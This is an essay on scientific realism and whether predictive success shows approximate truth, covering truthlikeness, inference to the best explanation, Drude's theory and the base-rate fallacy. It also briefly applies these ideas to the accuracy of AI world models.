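# Success as Evidence of Approximate Truth in Science and in AI

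## The inference from success to truth and the terms it uses

Scientific realism is the view that our best scientific theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about unobservable things such as electrons. The main argument for it appeals to the success of science. Physics, chemistry and biology produce correct predictions, sometimes to many decimal places, and technologies that work. Realists argue that this success would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. Philosophers have disputed this no-miracles argument since the 1960s. The same reasoning now appears in discussions of artificial intelligence. When a trained system predicts the weather or the shape of a protein well, people are inclined to conclude that it contains accurate information about how the weather or the protein works.

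### The inference in a plain case

Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, takes his example from Bas van Fraassen, realism's best-known critic. A householder hears scratching in the wall and small feet at night, finds cheese missing in the morning, and concludes that a mouse has moved in. The noises and the missing cheese are facts, a mouse would explain them, and no other available explanation does so as well. Philosophers call this pattern inference to the best explanation. It can go wrong even when all its premises are true, since the animal might be a rat. Musgrave therefore concludes only that it is reasonable to believe that there is a mouse, which can be true even if there isn't one.

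The scientific version replaces the mouse with something too small or too strange to see, and the noises with a theory's track record. According to the realist in *An Ignored Argument for Scientific Realism* (Devitt, 2020), so many predictions of the theory of viruses come true because there really are viruses.

J. J. C. Smart gave an early version of the argument in 1963. His opponents were instrumentalists, who hold that talk of electrons is only a device for predicting what galvanometers and cloud chambers will show. Smart argued that they must believe in a "cosmic coincidence", in which many observable events happen to occur just as they would if there were electrons, though nothing underlying connects them. Devitt points out that Smart later conflated two arguments, one about what explains the events themselves and one about what explains a theory's success in predicting them. For example,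 a virus explains a patient's fever, while the truth of the virus theory explains why its predictions about fevers are correct. Devitt thinks the argument about events is good and the argument about predictions is dubious, but most of the debate has been about predictions.

The no miracles argument takes its name from Hilary Putnam's statement that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a ...", which Bastianelli quotes from a 1975 book in *Putnam's no Miracles Argument*. In *What Is "Realism"?*, Putnam (1975) argues that if there are no electrons, no curved space-time and no DNA molecules, then nothing explains why calculations about them correctly predict what we observe. If these things do exist, the natural explanation is that the theories are partly true accounts of how they behave.

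Putnam, crediting Richard Boyd, adds that science also succeeds in how it searches for new theories. When a theory begins to fail in places, physicists look for a successor in which the old laws still hold approximately under certain conditions, as Newton's law of gravitation does within Einstein's theory. If they knew only that the old theory predicted well, they would have reason only to reproduce its correct predictions, which can be done in many other ways. Preserving the old laws is often the hardest way to build a successor, yet it has led to discoveries from Neptune to the positron. Boyd's explanation is that the terms of a mature science typically refer to real things and its laws are typically approximately true, so physicists who preserve them are searching in the right place.

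### Three claims that realism combines

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* divides the doctrine into metaphysical, semantic and epistemological parts. People who reject realism often reject only one of them.

The metaphysical claim is that the world exists, and is the way it is, independently of what we think about it. Idealists deny this, and people who hold that the world science investigates depends partly on our concepts deny it in a milder way. The semantic claim is that we should read theories literally. A sentence about electrons is about electrons, and it is true or false in the same way as a sentence about tables. Instrumentalists traditionally denied this. The epistemological claim is that our best theories, read literally, are true or approximately true, so science gives us knowledge of unobservable things as well as observable ones. Van Fraassen accepts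 literal reading but does not think the evidence obliges anyone to believe what a theory says about the unobservable.

Success bears directly only on the epistemological claim. Devitt sets mind-independence aside when he states the argument, because the argument supports the existence of viruses and electrons with roughly the properties that the theories assign to them. Musgrave notes that the argument also presupposes a notion of truth that goes beyond getting the observations right. If truth is defined as predictive success, the argument shows only that successful theories are successful.

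The word "best" also limits the claim. Realists defend only mature theories, which have survived long and severe testing, and they exclude theories contrived to fit facts already known. Both conditions are vague, and many realists try to sharpen them by asking for novel predictions.

### Success, prediction and accommodation

Musgrave uses "empirical success" to mean a theory's ability to yield true predictions about observable matters, along with the technology that often depends on those predictions. Success comes in degrees. For example, "All swans are white" worked well for European bird-watchers but fails in Australia, where some swans are black.

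Complete success is called empirical adequacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* quotes van Fraassen's short definition, that a theory is empirically adequate exactly if what it says about observable things and events is true. This includes events that nobody observes, so no finite set of tests can establish that a theory is empirically adequate. Musgrave counts two leaps beyond the evidence: from the tested instances of a regularity to all its instances, and from the tested regularities to all those the theory implies.

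Empirical adequacy is still weaker than truth. Ancient astronomers explained the nightly motion of the stars by an invisible sphere that carries them around the Earth once a day. The stars do appear to move that way, but there is no sphere. The distinction makes no difference for the mouse, because a mouse is observable and a hypothesis that is right about everything observable is right about the mouse. Electrons are unobservable, so a hypothesis can be empirically adequate and still be wrong about them. Van Fraassen holds that science aims at empirical adequacy and need not aim higher.

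Musgrave gives a simple example of why some successes are unimpressive. A scientist guesses that one quantity, P, depends linearly on another, Q. She measures twice: P is 3 when Q is 0, and 10 when Q is 1. Only one line passes through both points, P = 7Q + 3. The formula gives both measurements correctly, which is unsurprising because she used them to find it. If she then sets Q to 2, the formula predicts 17. She learns something if she measures 17, because nothing in how she constructed the formula ensured that result.

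A correct result that a theory was built or selected to yield is an accommodation. One that it was not built to yield is a novel prediction. Selection belongs in the definition because it has the same effect as construction: someone who tries a thousand curves and keeps the one that happens to pass through a third point has accommodated that point too. (Training an AI model is a selection of this kind on a vast scale, which makes it a real question which of its correct outputs are novel.)

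This account of novelty, based on construction, replaced one based on time. Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos counted a fact as novel if nobody knew it when the theory was proposed. The standard problem case is the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts slightly faster than Newtonian mechanics can easily explain. Astronomers knew of the shift decades before Einstein published general relativity in 1915, so it was not novel in this sense, yet it impressed physicists as a success of the new theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes Elie Zahar's proposal, under which the shift counts as novel because Einstein did not use it to construct the theory. Barnes's *The Paradox of Predictivism* lists another account, under which a result is novel if no rival theory explains it, and the shift counts as novel under that account too.

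Jarrett Leplin objected that the construction-based account makes a theory's standing depend on its author's biography, when what Einstein knew, hoped or intended should not matter. Musgrave's straight-line example suggests that the account can avoid this. The two measurements in the example were premises in the derivation of the formula, and whether a datum served as a premise depends on the derivation, not on what the scientist was thinking.

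Philosophers also dispute whether novelty matters in its own right. Patrick Maher imagined two people who endorse the same list of results for 100 coin tosses. One has watched the first 99 tosses, recites them and guesses the last. The other writes down the whole list in advance, and the first 99 entries then come true. Almost everyone trusts the second person's 100th entry more. Maher argues that this is because 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method, whereas reciting 99 known results requires only memory. On this view, novelty matters as a sign of a reliable method, not in its own right.

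Accommodated data can also strongly support a hypothesis, as an example of Colin Howson's shows. If we draw tickets many times from an urn, replacing each one, and find that 30 percent are black, we can conclude that about 30 percent of the tickets in the urn are black. We used the data to form this hypothesis, and they still support it very well. This is because we already trusted the description of the set-up and lacked only one number. In the straight-line example, the straightness itself is in doubt, and two points cannot test it because some straight line passes through any two points.

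### Why closeness to the truth is hard to define

Realists need the word "approximately" because most past theories, and very likely most present ones, contain errors. The idea is easy to apply to a single number. The solar system has eight planets, so "nine" is closer to the truth than "nine billion". Closeness to the truth differs from probability, since "there are nine planets" is nearly right even though it is certainly false. "There are zero or more planets" is certain but almost uninformative. It is harder to say which of two theories is closer to the truth overall when each makes many claims, some right and some wrong.

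Popper made the first serious attempt, in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). Take everything that follows logically from a theory and sort it into true consequences and false ones. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if

- every true consequence of B is also a consequence of A,
- every false consequence of A is also a consequence of B, and
- A has a true consequence that B lacks, or B has a false consequence that A lacks.

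Under Popper's definition, theory A is closer to the truth than theory B only if A adds truths without adding falsehoods, or drops falsehoods without losing truths. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Why Popper’s definition of truthlikeness fails*, give the proof in two short steps.

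Suppose A and B are both false, and A has a true consequence, a, that B lacks. Since A is false, it also has a false consequence, f. Then "a and f" is a false consequence of A. It does not follow from B, because B would then also imply a. So A has a false consequence that B lacks, which the definition does not allow.

Suppose instead that B has a false consequence, g, that A lacks, and let f again be a false consequence of A. In formal logic, "if f then g" is true whenever f is false, so it is true here. It follows from B because g does. It does not follow from A, because A implies f and would then also imply g. B therefore has a true consequence that A lacks, which the definition also forbids. Among false theories, then, adding a true consequence also adds a false one, and removing a false consequence also removes a true one.

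A toy example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) shows the problem with comparing false theories by their true and false consequences. Weather can be hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still, which makes eight possibilities. Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy, and one forecaster predicted "cold, rainy, windy" and another "cold, dry, still". The first forecast seems better, since it has one error and the second has three. But the first implies the falsehood "rainy and cold", which the second does not, and the second implies the truth "if cold, then dry", which the first does not. Counting consequences doesn't favor the first forecast either. If logically equivalent sentences count as one, each forecast has 128 consequences, 64 true and 64 false.

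Popper considered measuring closeness to the truth by true consequences alone. Any addition to a false theory would then bring it closer to the truth. For example, "There are nine planets and all of them are made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". Others have tried to count only the relevant consequences, so that "rainy" counts and "if cold, then dry" does not, but they then need a rule for deciding which consequences are relevant.

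### Counting errors, and Miller's reversal

Tichý proposed measuring how far a complete description is from the truth by counting the weather conditions it gets wrong, as people already do when they compare forecasts. If the actual weather is hot, rainy and windy, then "cold, rainy, windy" is at distance one and "cold, dry, still" is at distance three.

Forecasts that leave something open need a further rule, and each candidate has odd results. The simplest rule is to average the distance over all the possibilities that a claim allows. A claim that rules out nothing then has distance 1.5, while the false forecast "hot, rainy, still" has distance 1. This improves on Popper's definition, under which no false claim could be closer to the truth than an empty truth. But the true claim "hot or dry" also has distance 1.5, while the weaker "hot or dry or windy" has distance of about 1.43, so making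 a true claim more informative can move it further from the truth.

Miller raised a more damaging objection. Call weather Minnesotan if it is hot if and only if it is rainy, so that hot rainy days and cold dry days are both Minnesotan. Call it Arizonan if it is hot if and only if it is windy. Anyone who knows whether a day is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, and the other way round. The actual weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. Here are the false forecasts in both vocabularies:

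| Forecast in ordinary terms | Errors | The same forecast in Miller's terms | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

Closeness to the truth, when measured by counting errors, depends on the choice of words. Restating two false forecasts in another vocabulary can reverse which one counts as closer to the truth, although a true forecast stays true in either vocabulary.

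Miller defines his terms with "if and only if", but that does not make them artificial. Somebody who grew up with "Minnesotan" would correctly define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan", so neither vocabulary is logically more basic than the other.

A better reply is that some properties are natural, meaning they mark real divisions between things, and only errors about those properties should count. David Armstrong held that finding out which properties are natural is a job for developed science. On this view, we must know the natural properties before we can estimate closeness to the truth. Suppose all we learn is that it is raining. In ordinary terms, "cold, rainy, windy" then has one fewer error than "cold, dry, windy", whatever the rest of the weather turns out to be. In Miller's terms, we still can't tell which description is closer. Defenders answer that evidence can bear on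 naturalness too, for instance by showing which properties take part in causes and effects. This is convincing for weather, since rain wets the streets and Minnesotan days have no common effect of their own. It is less convincing for fundamental physics, where nobody has the final list of properties and where realists most want to speak of approximate truth.

Tichý instead replied that the two vocabularies do not describe the same possibilities. In ordinary terms, the actual weather and "cold, rainy, windy" differ in only one respect. In Miller's terms, they are as far apart as two descriptions can be. If a possibility's identity depends partly on which others are close to it, the translation fails and there is no contradiction. But then two groups of forecasters could watch the same sky and draw what looks like the same conclusion, yet one would be near the truth and the other far from it,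 with no reason to prefer either vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "rather unpalatable", and it forces the realist to return to the claim that some vocabularies are better than others.

### What remains usable

The reversal can also occur with ordinary terms. Suppose it is 20 degrees inside a house and 10 outside. One estimate is 21 inside and 10 outside, and a second is 21 and 11. The errors in the two temperatures add up to one degree for the first estimate and two for the second. The same situation can be described by the inside temperature and the difference between inside and outside, which is what matters for the heating bill. The true values are then 20 and 10. The first estimate gives 21 and 11, off by two degrees in total, and the second gives 21 and 10, off by one, so the second estimate is now the closer one.

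The first estimate gets the outside temperature right to within half a degree and the second does not, however anyone describes the house. A statement that names a quantity and a tolerance is either true or false, and translating it into another vocabulary doesn't change which. Only the overall score, which combines all the errors, depends on the vocabulary.

Musgrave recommends roughly this. He has come to think that trying to measure distance from the truth was a mistake, and that approximate truth is the truth of an approximation. "It is 4 o'clock" is approximately true if "it is 4 o'clock, give or take 5 minutes" is true. The same applies to theories that are right only within limits. "All swans are white" is false, but its true part, "all European swans are white", explains the bird-watchers' success. This account also partly answers a complaint in *Small-r realism* (2026), a draft chapter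 by the philosopher John Norton, that calling a theory approximately true tells us nothing about where it fails, because a stated quantity and tolerance give at least part of that information.

Without an overall score, there may be no answer to which of two theories is closer to the truth when each is more accurate than the other about something. Some errors also can't be measured by degree. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist, and a mistake about whether a substance exists can't be expressed as a percentage.

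### World models

For an AI system, approximate truth is naturally understood as accuracy about stated quantities. A world model is information inside a system that specifies how the system's environment is arranged or how it changes. For a robot in a corridor with ten marked positions, the world model might be a table that gives, for every position and command, the probability of ending up at each position next. From this table one can calculate the chance that any sequence of commands brings the robot to its charger. In a large neural network, any such information is spread over millions or billions of numerical settings rather than laid out in a readable table, so researchers have to recover it from the network's behaviour or internal activity.

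We can ask how accurate a table of numbers is, but it makes little sense to ask whether it is true, because it is not a set of sentences. If the command "forward" at position 4 really takes the robot to position 5 nine times in ten, and the table has 0.87, that entry is off by 0.03. We can then test the claim that every entry is within 0.05 of the real probability. The inference from success to truth becomes an inference from success to accuracy. The robot nearly always reaches its charger, so the entries in its table are probably close to the real probabilities.

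We still need to specify which quantity we are judging the model's accuracy on, because the choice can change the result. Suppose two stretches of the corridor look exactly alike. A model could predict every camera image correctly and still place the robot in the wrong stretch. It would be accurate about images but inaccurate about positions, much as a theory can be empirically adequate but false.

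## Whether truth is the best explanation of success

Realists who infer truth from success reason as the householder does about the mouse, except that they want to explain why a theory's predictions keep coming true. Applied to one theory, the inference that Musgrave defends runs as follows:

1. If a hypothesis is the best available explanation of a fact, it is reasonable to believe the hypothesis.
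2. The theory's predictions about observable things are true, including predictions of facts that nobody used to build it.
3. The theory's truth would explain this.
4. No available rival explains it as well.
5. So it is reasonable to believe that the theory is true.

The argument is deductively valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. Requiring the best explanation rules out far-fetched ones, such as the claim that Martians put marine fossils on mountaintops to surprise us. As with the mouse, the conclusion can be true even if the theory is false.

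Premise 2 is demanding because a theory with one false prediction is not true, so its truth can't explain anything. Musgrave therefore explains a theory's partial success by the truth of part of it. For example, Ptolemy wrongly put a motionless Earth at the center of the universe, but he correctly predicted when Mars, Jupiter and Saturn would seem to move backwards across the sky. In his model, each of these planets moves on a small circle, an epicycle, with a period of one year. A year is the time the Earth takes to go around the Sun, and these planets seem to move backwards when the Earth overtakes them. Ptolemy and Copernicus agreed on how the Earth, the Sun and these planets move relative to one another, and this true part of Ptolemy's theory explains his success.

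Lyons (2025), in *Scientific Realism*, disputes premise 3, which looks obvious because true premises yield true conclusions. Newton's laws alone do not predict where a point of light will appear in the sky. An astronomer has to add many other assumptions, and if any are false, the prediction can be wrong. The truth of the laws by itself therefore does not make success likely. Realists can reply that they mean the truth of the laws and the added assumptions together, but Lyons thinks too many successful predictions have come from false assumptions for that reply to be credible.

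He thinks approximate truth is an even worse explanation of success. Suppose we raise the electron's charge in current physics by one part in a billion and change nothing else. The new theory is extremely close to the old one, but the charges of electrons and protons no longer cancel, so it predicts that matter repels matter. This example is less damaging if we judge accuracy one quantity at a time. The altered theory is nearly right about each charge but wrong about whether they differ in size, and the predicted repulsion depends on that difference. A realist who states which quantities a theory gets right, and how closely, can also say which of its successes this accuracy explains.

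### One theory or the whole method

Musgrave's argument concerns one theory at a time. Boyd and the philosopher Stathis Psillos argue instead from the success of the methods scientists use to find theories. Busch, in *No new miracles, same old tricks*, separates the two arguments and credits Laudan with the underlying distinction between successful theories and successful methods.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abduction, another name for inference to the best explanation, sets out Boyd's reasoning. Scientists rely on accepted theories when they design experiments, assess data and choose between hypotheses. For example, they use theories to work out which outside influences could distort an experiment. Methods that depend so much on theory should fail if the theories are badly wrong, yet these methods keep producing theories that predict better. Boyd concludes that the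 background theories are approximately true. Since scientists mostly arrived at those theories by inference to the best explanation, he also concludes that this kind of inference is reliable.

This is more ambitious than Musgrave's argument, which assumes, without trying to prove, that explanation is a guide to reasonable belief. In *The No Miracles Intuition and the No Miracles Argument*, Worrall prefers the modest view of Henri Poincaré and others, and argues that Psillos's attempt at something stronger was bound to fail.

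### The charge of circularity

Laudan and Arthur Fine object that Boyd uses the kind of inference he is trying to defend. In *Arguing for the natural ontological attitude*, Rouse explains Fine's view that realists and instrumentalists disagree about whether virtues such as explanatory power are signs of truth. A realist who argues that realism is true because it explains the success of science has therefore already assumed that explanatory power is a sign of truth.

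Psillos replies with a distinction he credits to Richard Braithwaite. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is one of its premises, which always makes it worthless. It is rule-circular if its conclusion is about a rule of inference that the argument uses. Boyd's argument is rule-circular, and Psillos thinks this is harmless as long as using the rule does not guarantee a favorable conclusion about it. He says Boyd's argument meets this condition because someone who infers to the best explanation could have found that something other than approximate truth best explains the success of science.

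The encyclopedia entry tests this reply on an imaginary community whose scientists always infer to the worst explanation. Their theories fail constantly. They reason that the worst explanation of this failure would be that their rule is reliable, so they conclude, by that rule, that it is. Their argument is also rule-circular, and using the rule did not guarantee the verdict, yet the argument is absurd.

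Psillos's second condition, that we must have no reason to doubt the rule, excludes this case because the community has plenty of reason to doubt its rule. But inference to the best explanation also leads to some false beliefs, and nobody has said how many it would take to make the rule doubtful. Psillos also grants that a rule-circular argument need not persuade a critic and may only reassure people who already trust the rule. This is a large concession, since Smart and Putnam offered the argument as a reason to abandon instrumentalism. Musgrave avoids the circularity because his conclusion is about a theory, not a rule, but Fine would deny his premise 1.

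Other defenders of inference to the best explanation point to its past successes. Astronomers inferred that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, and they later found Neptune with a telescope. Each such success is evidence that the method works, and citing it doesn't assume that the method is reliable. However, astronomers could check this inference only because people can see planets. A critic can accept the method for observable things such as planets and mice and still doubt it for unobservable things such as electrons.

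### The best of a bad lot

Premise 4 compares a theory only with its available rivals. Van Fraassen objected in 1989 that the best of the explanations people have thought of may be "the best of a bad lot", because the true one may not be among them. *A Defence of Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, emphasizes that the realist needs a reason to think the truth lies inside the lot, while the critic does not have to show that it probably lies outside. Ranking the members of the lot against one another does not supply that reason.

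Psillos answers that scientists' background knowledge rules out most conceivable hypotheses, so the truth has a good chance of being among the few that remain. Ladyman and colleagues reply that this requires the background theories to be true, not merely empirically adequate, and that the best-known arguments for their truth are themselves inferences to the best explanation.

Psillos also argues that the objection applies to van Fraassen's own view. Van Fraassen thinks that scientists can reasonably accept theories as empirically adequate, but Psillos asks how they know that the lot contains an empirically adequate theory. Ladyman and colleagues answer that a true theory may have indefinitely many rivals that agree with it about everything observable. They give the example of Bohm's mechanics, which makes the same predictions as elementary quantum mechanics but gives a different account of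 what particles are doing. Such rivals are all empirically adequate, so finding an empirically adequate theory takes far less luck than finding the true one. This is a fair answer, though it still means that believing a theory to be empirically adequate might take some luck.

Philosophers have tried to repair the inference in several ways. One is to add "none of the above" to the list of candidate explanations, which guarantees that the truth is somewhere on it. But the hypothesis that neither Einstein's special relativity nor Lorentz's rival ether theory is true makes no definite predictions, so nobody can say how well it explains anything. Musgrave adopted another repair, accepting the best explanation only if it is also satisfactory, but there is no agreed standard for what counts as satisfactory. Theo Kuipers proposed concluding only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than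 its rivals. This follows more naturally from a comparison, but it is much weaker than realism, because a theory can be closer to the truth than its rivals and still be far from it. For example, "there are nine thousand planets" is closer to the truth than "there are nine billion". Kuipers's proposal also requires comparing whole theories for closeness to the truth, which is open to Miller's objection.

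The objection has little force against the householder, who knows from experience which animals live in walls, but physicists have no comparable experience of what matter might be made of. How seriously they should take the objection depends partly on how often scientists have overlooked better theories. Philosophers discuss this as the problem of unconceived alternatives.

### Whether realism explains anything in the way science does

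Even if truth is the best available explanation of success, it may not be good enough to accept. In *The No-Miracles Argument for Realism*, Frost-Arnold argues that scientists usually reject an explanation that neither makes new predictions nor connects facts that previously seemed unrelated. A classic example of such an explanation comes from Molière's doctor, who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

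Frost-Arnold's main historical case is more serious. At the end of the nineteenth century, Hans Driesch halved early sea urchin embryos and found that each half could grow into a smaller, normally proportioned animal. He thought no machine could do this, so he proposed that a non-physical factor, an entelechy, guides an embryo's development. Most of his contemporaries did not accept this, even though they could not explain his results. The entelechy led to no new tests, as Driesch agreed, and it unified nothing, since every species needed its own. Newton's gravity, by contrast, connected the planets, comets, falling bodies and the tides.

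Frost-Arnold thinks realism, like the vitalists' entelechy, adds no new predictions. Quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and charged matter, makes the same predictions whether we take it to be approximately true or merely empirically adequate. The objection applies especially to Putnam, Boyd and Psillos, because they present realism as a scientific hypothesis that should be judged by scientists' standards.

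Realists can reply that realism does predict that mature theories will succeed in new applications. Frost-Arnold answers that the plain generalization "mature theories are successful" predicts this too, just as "opium makes people sleepy" predicts what will happen to the next patient. Realists might also say that realism predicts few radical changes of theory, because most successful theories are approximately true and most approximately true theories, once found, are kept. But two statements about "most" cannot be chained in this way. Most professors are over 30, and most people over 30 are not professors, but it does not follow that most professors are not professors. In any case, scientists prefer small changes to large ones, which would keep theories stable whether or not they are true.

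Frost-Arnold also does not accept that realism unifies the success of physics with that of biology, since the generalization about mature theories already covers both.

These arguments are strong against Boyd's version, in which realism explains the success of science as a whole, but they do not apply to the inferences scientists make within a science. General relativity, for example, easily meets Frost-Arnold's standard because it explains both the shift in Mercury's orbit and the bending of light by gravity. He accepts this, and adds that a realist could drop the idea that philosophers may use only scientific methods.

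### Selection

Van Fraassen offers an explanation of success that does not mention truth. He wrote in 1980 that theories are born into "a life of fierce competition" and that only the successful ones survive. Scientists have successful theories in much the same way that a forest has well-adapted animals, because the others have died out.

Leplin replies with a comparison to tennis. The Wimbledon tournament explains why its finalists are such good players, because it eliminates weaker ones. But to explain why two particular finalists are so good, we have to talk about their strength, training and strokes. In the same way, selection explains why scientists have successful theories but not why a particular theory, such as general relativity, is successful. Lyons notes that van Fraassen conceded this point when he introduced the selection explanation.

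Leplin's reply works best for novel predictions. Suppose 1,024 people each write down a different sequence of ten heads and tails, and someone then tosses a coin ten times. Exactly one person will be right every time. Selection fully explains why we end up with someone who has a perfect record, and that person has only an even chance of calling the next toss correctly. If they then called the next fifty tosses correctly, we would want to know how. The same is true of theories that scientists selected because they fit old data, if those theories then correctly predict new kinds of data. Musgrave makes the same point when he insists on novel predictions.

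The reply does not show that truth is what explains a theory's success. The success must come from something about the theory, just as a tennis player's success must come from something about the player, but it could be that the theory correctly describes lasting regularities in what we observe. Van Fraassen said this was true of the surviving theories. The question is then whether being right about observable regularities is enough to explain success.

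### Empirical adequacy and "as if"

Musgrave thinks empirical adequacy obviously does not explain success, because we cannot explain why a theory is empirically adequate by saying that it is empirically adequate. He is right that this is circular, but the circle arises because he takes complete empirical adequacy as the fact to be explained. Empirical adequacy can explain why a theory has passed the tests so far without circularity, though the explanation is shallow. It is like saying that all the ravens we have seen were black because all ravens are black, which leaves out the pigments that make them black.

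A second rival explanation is that the world behaves as if the theory were true. Leplin named this position surrealism, short for "surrogate realism". Musgrave considers it a fancy way of saying that the theory is empirically adequate. Saying that things are as if it had rained does not explain wet streets the way rain does. Leplin objects that we can use surrealism to predict observations only if we already assume that the theory's truth would show up in them, which is the realist's explanation.

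Kyle Stanford proposed a third rival explanation in 2000, that a theory succeeds because its predictions are close to those of the true theory, whatever that theory is. This fits Ptolemy, whose predictions were close to those of Copernicus. Musgrave objects that the explanation works in Ptolemy's case only because we can say what the true account is and which parts of Ptolemy's system correspond to it. Without these details, he argues, Stanford is again saying only that things are as if Ptolemy were right. The proposal is still awkward for realists, because it describes how a false theory could succeed, and scientists could not tell that this was happening if nobody had thought of the true theory.

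So truth is a deeper explanation than any of these rivals. Musgrave admits that no evidence could favor it over them, since all of them have the same observable consequences. He compares the rivals to Philip Gosse's idea that God created the world in 4004 BC just as if nineteenth-century geology were true. No fossil could refute Gosse, but scientists dismissed him anyway. Van Fraassen replies that not everything needs a deeper explanation. If every regularity needed one, the deeper facts would need one too, and the demand would never end. The two sides therefore disagree, as Fine and the realists do, about whether a deeper explanation that makes no new predictions gives us a reason to believe it.

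### Success by coincidence

In *Two Wrongs Make One Right*, Pizzochero (2025) describes a theory that he thinks succeeded by luck, an explanation of success that realists and their critics usually both reject. Metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well. Dividing a metal's thermal conductivity by its electrical conductivity and by the temperature gives the Lorenz number, which is nearly the same for every metal, about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. At 0 °C it ranges from 2.12 × 10⁻⁸ for sodium to 2.90 × 10⁻⁸ for niobium.

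In 1900 Paul Drude explained why the Lorenz number is nearly constant. He treated the electrons in a metal as a gas of classical particles that move freely and bounce off fixed ions. His theory implies a Lorenz number of 1.10 × 10⁻⁸ for all metals at all temperatures, though Drude himself got 2.20 × 10⁻⁸ because of a mistaken factor of two. He had used no conductivity data to build the theory, so this was a novel prediction in the construction-based sense. Many physicists took it as strong evidence that his picture was right.

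Electrons in metals do not behave this way. In 1928 Arnold Sommerfeld redid the calculation with quantum mechanics and got 2.44 × 10⁻⁸. His calculation shows that Drude came so close because his errors cancelled. The Lorenz number depends on the electrons' heat capacity, which is the energy needed to warm them by one degree, multiplied by the square of their speed. At room temperature, Drude's value for the heat capacity was about 100 times too large and his value for the squared speed was about 100 times too small. In his theory the speed also depended on temperature and the heat capacity did not, when the reverse is true, and these errors cancel as well.

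Pizzochero then asks what would have happened if Drude had corrected only one of his errors:

| Calculation | Speed squared | Heat capacity | Lorenz number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drude | about 100 times too small | about 100 times too large | about half the measured value |
| Drude with the right speed | right | about 100 times too large | about 100 times too large |
| Drude with the right heat capacity | about 100 times too small | right | about 100 times too small |
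| Sommerfeld | right | right | matches measurement |

Making Drude's theory more accurate about electrons would have made its prediction much worse. Pizzochero concludes that coincidence can be a real explanation of a theory's success, and that success does not always increase with truth. He adds that coincidence can combine with Stanford's explanation, because Drude's prediction was close to that of a better theory by luck.

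Musgrave allows for lucky accidents, and he can answer some cases of canceling errors. If scientists adjust one false assumption until it makes up for another, they are using the known fact to get the right result, which is accommodation. Drude made no such adjustment, so this answer does not apply to his case.

Drude's success was only partly luck. In Sommerfeld's theory, the ratio between the energy of the fastest electrons and the typical energy of heat determines the size of both of Drude's errors. His value for one quantity is too small and his value for the other is too large by about the same factor, so the errors cancel in every metal. Drude was also right that the same electrons carry both charge and heat, which is why their density and the time between collisions drop out of the calculation. A realist could argue that these true parts of the theory partly explain its success. Pizzochero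 does not rule out such a defense, but he expects it to be difficult because Sommerfeld's theory replaced Drude's equations for speed and heat capacity.

Another realist reply is that one lucky theory does not matter. Some students get high marks by cheating, but understanding is still the best explanation of high marks in general. Pizzochero finds this reply too easy, because realists usually defend their view by examining particular theories, and saying that most successful theories are true would not tell us which ones to believe. But the comparison suggests a remedy, since an examiner who suspects a student can set a different question. Drude's errors cancel when we multiply the two quantities, but measuring the electrons' heat capacity alone would show that his value was about 100 times too large.

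## How probable success makes truth, and what many applications add

Drude's calculation shows that a false theory can pass an impressive test by luck. Many realists argue that such luck is rare. They reason that a false theory would very probably have failed, so a theory that succeeded is very probably true. Colin Howson objected in 2000 that this conclusion does not follow, because it also depends on how common true theories were to begin with. In *Exhuming the no-miracles argument* (2013), he rejected a later defense of the argument, along with "all realistic hope" of reviving the argument.

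### The base-rate fallacy

Bayes's theorem shows what is missing. Let t be the probability that a true theory succeeds, f the probability that a false one does, and b the base rate, the share of true theories among all those considered. ("True" is short for "approximately true" here.) The probability that a successful theory is true is then

t × b / (t × b + f × (1 − b))

The numerator is the share of theories that are both true and successful, and the denominator is the share that are successful.

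Suppose that a true theory succeeds with probability t = 0.9, a false theory succeeds with probability f = 0.1, and one theory in a hundred is true. Out of 1,000 theories, 10 are true, and 9 of those succeed. Of the 990 false theories, 99 succeed. So only 9 of the 108 successful theories are true, and the probability that a successful theory is true is about 0.083. Both of the realist's premises hold in this example, since true theories usually succeed and false ones usually fail, but a successful theory is still probably false.

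*Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Magnus and Callender, 2004) compares this to a medical test. One person in 1,000 has a disease. The test detects every case but also comes out positive for 5 percent of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 51 test positive, and only one of them is ill. Many people, including physicians, assume that anyone who tests positive is very probably ill.

The calculation is easier with odds. Before the theory succeeds, the odds that it is true are 1 to 99. Success multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, t/f, which is 9 here, so they become 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. Success is evidence for a theory whenever true theories succeed more often than false ones. But with a likelihood ratio of 9, one success makes the theory more likely true than false only if the base rate is above 0.1.

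Magnus and Callender think realists cannot supply the base rate, which is the share of current theories that are true. If realists know it even roughly, they must have some other way to tell, and they don't need the no-miracles argument. If they don't know it, they have to assume that it is substantial, which is what anti-realists dispute. A doctor can find out who has a disease by waiting to see who falls ill or by ordering a better test. Nobody can check theories this way, because no later sign settles whether a theory is true.

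A realist might add the premise that current theories are very likely to succeed. Magnus and Callender try this with a success probability of 0.9 for an arbitrary theory, 0.95 for a true one and 0.05 for a false one. The probability that a successful theory is true is then 0.997. But these figures are consistent only if about 94 percent of the theories are true, so the realist has already assumed a high base rate. Sampling the theories that mature sciences now accept would not justify the premise. Scientists accepted those theories largely because they were successful, so even the false ones in the sample would be successful.

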